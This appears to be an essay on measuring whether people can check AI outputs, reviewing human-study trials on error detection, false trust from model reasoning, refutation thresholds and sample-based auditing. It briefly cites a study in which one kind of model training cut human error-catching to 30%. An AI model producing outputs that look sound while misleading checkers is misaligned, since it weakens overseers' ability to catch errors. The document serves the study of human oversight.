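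Asking people to locate the faulty step can reveal large differences between formats. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people recruited from university classes AI reasoning in six formats, some of it with an error deliberately inserted. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct versions. When the reasoning began with an explicit plan, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%, yet slightly more people preferred the version with the plan.

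However, each person saw the same problem in all six formats, with an error in some versions but not in others, so they could have found errors by comparing the versions. Nobody can do that with a single AI output, so in a test of checkability, each person should see only one version of a given output. Each format also received at most 50 judgments, divided between correct and faulty versions.

### The same answer without the reasoning

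Someone can judge an AI solution correctly without using its reasoning, by solving the problem themselves or finding the answer implausible. To find out what the reasoning contributes, the experiment needs a randomly assigned comparison group that sees only the problem and the answer and has the same time and aids.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) included such a group in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high school graduates to judge the model DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They chose people who knew the basics but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and received a small bonus for every correct verdict. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the problem and the answer.

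| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 0.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 46.0% | 0.6 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 49.0% | 0.4 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not the answers are correct, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's judgment. The figures for the full reasoning are a little more favourable. People who saw it accepted more right answers (higher completeness) but no more wrong ones (unchanged soundness), so d′ rose about as much as it did with arguments on both sides.

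Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. But without the comparison group, a researcher might have credited the reasoning with helping people catch 46% of the wrong answers, when people caught the same share without the reasoning.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered factual questions after seeing an AI's answer to each. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Adding links to sources instead raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68%. Letting people compare an answer with independent evidence may therefore do more to help them reject wrong answers than a fuller explanation. These rates would not apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers picked questions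 that most people get wrong and asked an AI to justify the wrong answers.

Participants' accounts suggest why reasoning can fail to help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed the work of AI agents that do tasks on a computer. Several who accepted a wrong result explained that the process had looked reasonable.

The comparison must be adjusted for proofs, because a wrong proof can have a true conclusion. Someone who sees only the theorem can't tell whether the proof is valid. The comparison group could instead see the theorem and a short outline of the method. If that group identifies as many wrong proofs as people who read the full text, the details are not helping readers find the errors.

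### What would refute the claim

Researchers should decide before the trial which results would count against the claim. Take again the claim that checkers miss fewer than 1% of wrong outputs, and suppose the trial includes 300 independent judgments of wrong outputs:

- With no misses, the result supports the claim at 95% confidence.
- With one to six misses, it settles nothing.
- With seven or more, it refutes the claim, because there is only about a 3% chance of so many misses if the true rate is 1%.

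The middle range is wide, and people may be tempted to treat a result within it as a success. The true miss rate could easily be 2% even when an experiment finds only two misses in 300, or 0.7%.

Several other results would refute a claim of checkability even if the overall catch rate were high. Checkers might reject too many correct outputs, catch far fewer errors when errors are rare, or reject wrong outputs without being able to name a real fault in them. If the answer-only group catches just as many wrong outputs, the outputs may still be checkable, but not because of the reasoning.

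### Three trials compared with these requirements

The table compares three trials with the main requirements. All three used AI-written solutions to problems with known answers.

| | Kirchner and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Palod and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Natural | Seeded | Natural |
| Answer key | Final answer | Labelled faulty step | Final answer |
| Share of outputs wrong | 50% | 90% | 50% |
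| Checkers had to locate the error | No | Yes | No |
| Time | 45 seconds each, up to four hours in total | No limit, ten solutions | About 20 minutes for eight problems |
| Answer-only group | No | No | Yes |

The trial by Kirchner and colleagues is by far the largest, with 15,983 judgments. About 8,000 of them concerned wrong solutions, which is plenty even after allowing for clustering. But the researchers excluded about a third of the problems in each round, including some that the model always got wrong. The model's mistakes on those problems may be easier or harder to see than the ones people were tested on.

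Zhou and colleagues had the best measure of whether people really found the error, but their trial provides little evidence about completeness because each student saw only one correct solution.

The trial by Palod and colleagues comes closest to refuting a claim that AI output is checkable. Its readers caught 46% of errors in about 100 judgments, so even a modest claim of 80% soundness fails for these readers and problems. The trial doesn't show that a physics teacher with an hour to spare would do as badly.

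None of the three experiments made wrong outputs rare or kept people checking for a full working day. A new trial could combine their strengths at a reasonable cost by using natural errors, asking people to locate them, and adding an answer-only group. Short problems would be enough to test the design before anyone pays experts to read long proofs.

### Is the bar too high?

One objection is that human work doesn't meet this standard either. When experimenters plant major flaws in papers, journal reviewers miss most of them, yet scientists still use the papers that reviewers approve.

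But scientists have other reasons to trust those papers. They may know the authors' earlier work, and later researchers may repeat the experiment or discover the mistake when they build on the result. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* similarly describes confidence in AI proofs as accumulating through formal checking, human reconstruction, independent reuse and public correction. People can reasonably rely on an AI output for such reasons without being able to check it themselves, but they shouldn't call it checkable.

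The threshold an experiment must meet depends on how the output will be used. If people miss no more than 13 errors in 100 independent judgments of wrong outputs, the experiment shows with 95% confidence that they catch more than 80%. If 10% of outputs are wrong and people reject 10% of the correct ones, an 80% catch rate leaves about 2.4% of accepted outputs wrong. That may be good enough for a first draft of a program that people will test anyway, but not for a drug dose.

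Testing a strong claim seems impractical for research mathematics because it would take so much reviewing time. First Proof's 30 referees produced roughly 100 reviews in two days, or about 0.6 working days per review. If one proof in ten is wrong, referees would need to complete about 3,000 reviews to encounter 299 wrong proofs, which would take around 1,800 working days. Mathematicians could test a weaker claim with far fewer reviews, or rely on computer-checked proofs and test how well people judge the formal statements.

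### Is it enough to check a sample?

Factories inspect samples instead of every item, and people could do the same with AI outputs. But a sample reveals only the errors that the checkers catch. Suppose 10% of a large batch is wrong and people check 300 outputs chosen at random. About 30 of those outputs will be wrong. If the checkers catch 63% of them, they will find about 19 and conclude that about 6% of the batch is wrong.

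A sample with no detected errors can be just as misleading. If perfect checkers find nothing wrong in 299 outputs, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the batch is wrong. That limit rises to about 1.6% if checkers catch 63% of errors, and to about 3.3% if they catch only 30%, as people did after one kind of model training in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models may be misled too.

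So sampling still requires measuring the catch rate. Once that's known, sampling is a low-effort way to estimate how often a system is wrong and to notice when it gets worse.

Checking a sample also estimates the error rate of the whole batch, but doesn't show whether a particular output outside the sample is correct. If 1% of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts were wrong, about seven would contain an error. A mathematician who wanted to build on one of the manuscripts would still have to find out whether it was one of those seven.
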